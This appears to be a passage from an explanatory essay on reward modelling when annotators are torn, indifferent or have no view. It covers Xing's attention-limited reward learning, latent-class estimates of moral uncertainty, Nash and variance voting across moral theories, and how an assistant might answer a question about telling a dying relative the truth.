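P(A) = w × P(A given a view) + (1 − w) × default habit

The default habit is the probability that someone with no view picks A, perhaps because A is longer or appears on the left. Converse divided the public into a hard core and a remainder who guess, which has the same form with a default of one half.

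Forced choices alone cannot reveal these quantities. If 70% of annotators choose A, all the following explanations fit:

| Chance of having a view | Choose A, given a view | Default habit | Score gap among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | irrelevant | 0.85 |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 2.20 |
| 50% | 40% | 100% | −0.41 |
| 0% | nobody has a view | 70% | none |

When people without a view pick A 100% of the time, most people with a view favor B, and A's majority comes from people who always pick, for example, the longer answer. Balancing the length and position of the answers would bring that default rate close to 50%, but the result could still come from either many people with a slight lean or a few with a strong one.

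A "no view" button would supply the missing number. An annotator presses it with probability 1 − w and chooses each other label with probability w times the probability that the four-label formula gives that label. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the training error splits into one part that depends on w and another that depends on the scores. If the reward model predicts w as a separate output, training on a "no view" label changes its estimate of how many people have an opinion on such questions without changing either answer's scores.

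The button would help even if some people without a view guessed instead of pressing it. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators have a view and choose A by 45 to 5. Of the other 50, 30 press the button and 20 guess, splitting evenly. The recorded choices then favor A by 55 to 15, a score gap of 1.30. The gap would be 2.20 if only the people with a view chose, and 0.85 if all 100 had to choose.

This five-label model is a proposal, and none of the studies described so far fits it to real annotations.

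### Attention, default habits and reward

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a related model in which annotators may overlook part of the difference between two answers. The log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of A's share divided by B's, are

default + attention × reward gap

With a default of 0 and attention of 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With attention of 0, the choice depends only on the default, as it does for an annotator with no view. For attention between 0 and 1, the formula behaves differently from one that uses the probability that an annotator has a view. For example, if the reward gap is 6 and the default is 0, annotators with attention of 0.5 choose A 95% of the time. If instead half the annotators have no view and guess, A is chosen only 75% of the time, and a larger gap can't raise its share above that.

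In Xing's model, the reward gap is the difference an annotator would find after taking in everything relevant. An even split can therefore mean that the answers are close in value or that an important difference is hard to notice. For example, an answer about the dying relative might include a reassuring claim about how much time is left that most annotators wouldn't realize is false.

Xing proves that choice shares alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. If 60% of annotators choose A, the log-odds are 0.41. A reward gap of 0.41 in A's favor with full attention fits this result, and so does a gap of 4.1 with a tenth of the attention. A gap of 1 in B's favor also fits, if attention is full and the default favors A by 1.41. When each pair can have its own default, any set of rewards fits the data. Without defaults, the majority choice on each pair shows which answer is better,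 but not by how much.

Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model solves this problem. Even if the developer knows how attentive annotators are, the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

Uneven attention among annotators can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators barely notice what makes A better, so they choose it only 60% of the time over either B or C. B's advantage over C is obvious, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if all pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.1 points above A because B's large margin over C raises its score.

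To look for signs of this in real data, Xing analyzed 15,001 decisive votes comparing 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people on different questions could too. The excess also became weaker when Xing counted ties as half-wins.

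### Which extra data would help

A developer can measure a position habit by swapping which answer appears on the left. If people choose answer A 71% of the time when it is on the left and 52.5% of the time when it is on the right, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.9 and 0.1. The average, 0.5, comes from the answers themselves, and position adds or subtracts 0.4. But that 0.5 is still attention multiplied by the reward gap, and separating the two requires evidence about how people reached their choices.

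Xing recommends response times and other measures of effort, and supports this with an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, whereas one choice carried only 0.0001. (A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip.)

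This modestly supports recording how long annotators take to make moral comparisons. Everyone could see the bars, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences that people overlook. Response time alone also can't identify an annotator with no view, and it didn't improve the reward models in *ResponseRank*.

A developer might learn more by changing how much attention annotators pay than by measuring it. The developer could give a random half of the annotators extra time and a list of the factual differences between the answers. If A's share rises from 55% to 90%, the difference was probably hard to notice. If it stays at 55%, the answers may be close, or the extra help may not have worked. Even a large rise would not show that people had a moral view beforehand, because some may have formed one while reading the list.

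Attention and having a view need separate measures, because an annotator may read every word and still find no reason to prefer either answer.

### An early attempt to estimate moral uncertainty from choices

Researchers were extracting moral uncertainty from people's choices before this work on annotators' attention. In *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) surveyed 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport schemes that changed car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. They fitted a *latent-class model*, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and estimates each group's size and priorities together.

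The researchers chose three groups because they found them easier to interpret, although a standard statistical criterion supported at least four. About 14% of people cared mainly about lower taxes, 22% cared mostly about shorter journeys, and 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries.

Martinho and colleagues then redefined credence in a moral view as the share of the population that holds it. An AI system choosing policies for this society would average each policy's value across the groups, weighted by group size. In one example, one scheme cuts taxes and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths, and another does the reverse. The tax-focused group prefers the first scheme by 3.8 points and the time-focused group by 3.3, but the largest group prefers the safer scheme by 4.1. The safer scheme's weighted average is about 1.4 points higher, even though two of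 the three groups prefer the other scheme.

Keeping the groups separate made little difference overall. The system with three groups ranked the 16 original schemes in the same order as a system with one set of priorities. The two systems disagreed on only 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies.

The method estimates disagreement between people, so if all the commuters were torn in the same way, the model could place them in one group and estimate no moral uncertainty. A choice model of this kind also gives smaller weights to people who follow a set of priorities unsteadily than to people who follow the same priorities firmly, so a torn group would have less influence than its size suggests.

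A latent-class model could include a group whose weights are all zero, but that group would contain both people with no view and people who judged all the schemes equal. Later work on language models that uses hidden groups, including Chidambaram and colleagues' study of annotator types, faces the same ambiguity.

### Acting on more than one moral view

A system whose reward model separates these states still needs a rule for acting on them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple agents that divide their credence among several moral theories. Each theory has its own reward function, and the designer sets the credences from personal belief or a survey. When the rewards share a scale, the agent can maximize their credence-weighted sum, a rule called expected choiceworthiness. When they don't, Ecoffet and Lehman use a voting method to combine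 the theories.

*Nash voting* treats each theory as a voter with a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, weighted by the theory's credence. The voters learn to vote strategically. If there is only one decision, each uses its whole budget to get its favorite action. The theory with the most credence then wins, even if it has little at stake, and a compromise that is no theory's favorite cannot win.

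*Variance voting* removes the strategy. For each theory, it subtracts the average score of the available actions and divides by a standard deviation, so that a theory doesn't gain influence just because its scores are larger numbers. The standard deviation is calculated over all the situations the agent may meet, so a theory has more influence when, by its own scores, the choice matters more.

The torn annotator's views can illustrate both methods. He gave 0.6 credence to an honesty view and 0.4 to a kindness view, which scored three answers as follows:

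| Answer | Honesty view | Kindness view | Variance vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the relative | 10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| B: stay silent | 0 | 30 | −0.46 |
| C: tell only if the relative asks | 7 | 25 | 0.39 |

If this were the agent's only decision, Nash voting would choose A and variance voting would choose C. But variance voting also has a flaw, because adding an answer that neither view would ever choose can change the result. If there were also an answer D that recommended a cruel lie, scoring −5 on the honesty view and −300 on the kindness view, much of the kindness view's influence would go into opposing D. The votes for A and C would become 0.89 and 0.66, so A would win.

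Ecoffet and Lehman found the same strengths and flaws in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, the agent could let a trolley hit a crowd, divert it toward two people, or push a large man into its path. One theory favored pushing him and the other favored doing nothing. Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, while variance voting diverted it when the agent's credences in the two theories were similar. In another grid world, adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory favored changed what variance voting chose. Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits how far anyone can repair such flaws. If a deterministic voting rule never chooses an action when every theory prefers another, and also ignores irrelevant options, it must follow a single theory every time.

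Szabo and colleagues, who cite both this work and that of Martinho and colleagues, propose a trimmed average as a second remedy for fanaticism, besides the weighted median. It leaves out the most extreme evaluations. In their firefighting example, leaving out the lowest and highest 1% would remove the strict-duty theory and send the robot into the left room. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) is more recent work on moral decisions in reinforcement learning.

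These methods need separate scores from each moral view, but a reward model that outputs a single number can't provide them. A theory on which every action is equally good has no effect on a variance vote, whereas an annotator with no view has no credences to enter into the vote.

### What an assistant could do about the dying relative

Suppose a developer has collected the five kinds of label, and the reward model can predict how often each would occur. When a user asks whether to tell the dying relative the truth, an assistant could respond differently depending on which label is most common:

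| Most annotators report | What the assistant could do | Evidence from the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons on both sides | Explain both and ask what would decide between them | Compromise between moral theories tested in grid worlds, but not this kind of answer |
| The two pieces of advice are equally good | Choose on other grounds, such as clarity or the user's wishes | Proposal without a test |
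| No view | Treat the moral question as unanswered and seek other evidence | Proposal without a test |

If most annotators are torn, the assistant could explain why honesty matters here and how the truth might hurt. It could then ask about the facts that those annotators say would decide the matter, such as whether the relative has wanted to know. If the user still wants a recommendation, the assistant could give one and say how close the decision is.

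A developer could train for this by rewarding answers that explain both sides in proportion to the predicted conflict. Suppose a direct recommendation scores 2, an answer that explains both sides scores 1, and the bonus is twice the chance of an "incomparable" label. At a 98% chance, the answer that explains both sides scores 2.96, more than the direct recommendation. At the 17% chance that the model gives for evenly matched answers, it scores only about 1.3. This would discourage the assistant from hedging on every question. However, if annotators with no view also choose "incomparable", the bonus would teach the assistant to present unfamiliar questions as painful dilemmas.

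When annotators judge the two pieces of advice equally good, explaining both at length would waste the user's time. The assistant could recommend whichever fits the user's situation or is easier to carry out.

If most annotators have no view, the developer has few opinions to go on. If 40 of 100 annotators have a view and 30 of them favor telling, that is 75% of those with a view, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Better evidence might come from hospice chaplains, from families who have faced the decision, or from annotators who have first read about such cases. The developer may also have written guidance that covers the question.

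In the meantime, the assistant could help the user by offering relevant facts and asking about the family, without suggesting that most people would tell or that most people find the question agonizing.

Many questions will produce a mixture of responses. If 30 annotators choose A, 10 choose B, 30 are torn, 10 judge the answers equal and 20 have no view, then three-eighths of those with a view are torn. No formula determines how large that share must be before the assistant should explain both sides instead of recommending A. A threshold that is too low will make the assistant evasive, while one that is too high will make it press one side of a question that many thoughtful people cannot settle. The developer could choose a threshold by showing both kinds of answer to people who have faced such a decision and asking which would have helped them more.
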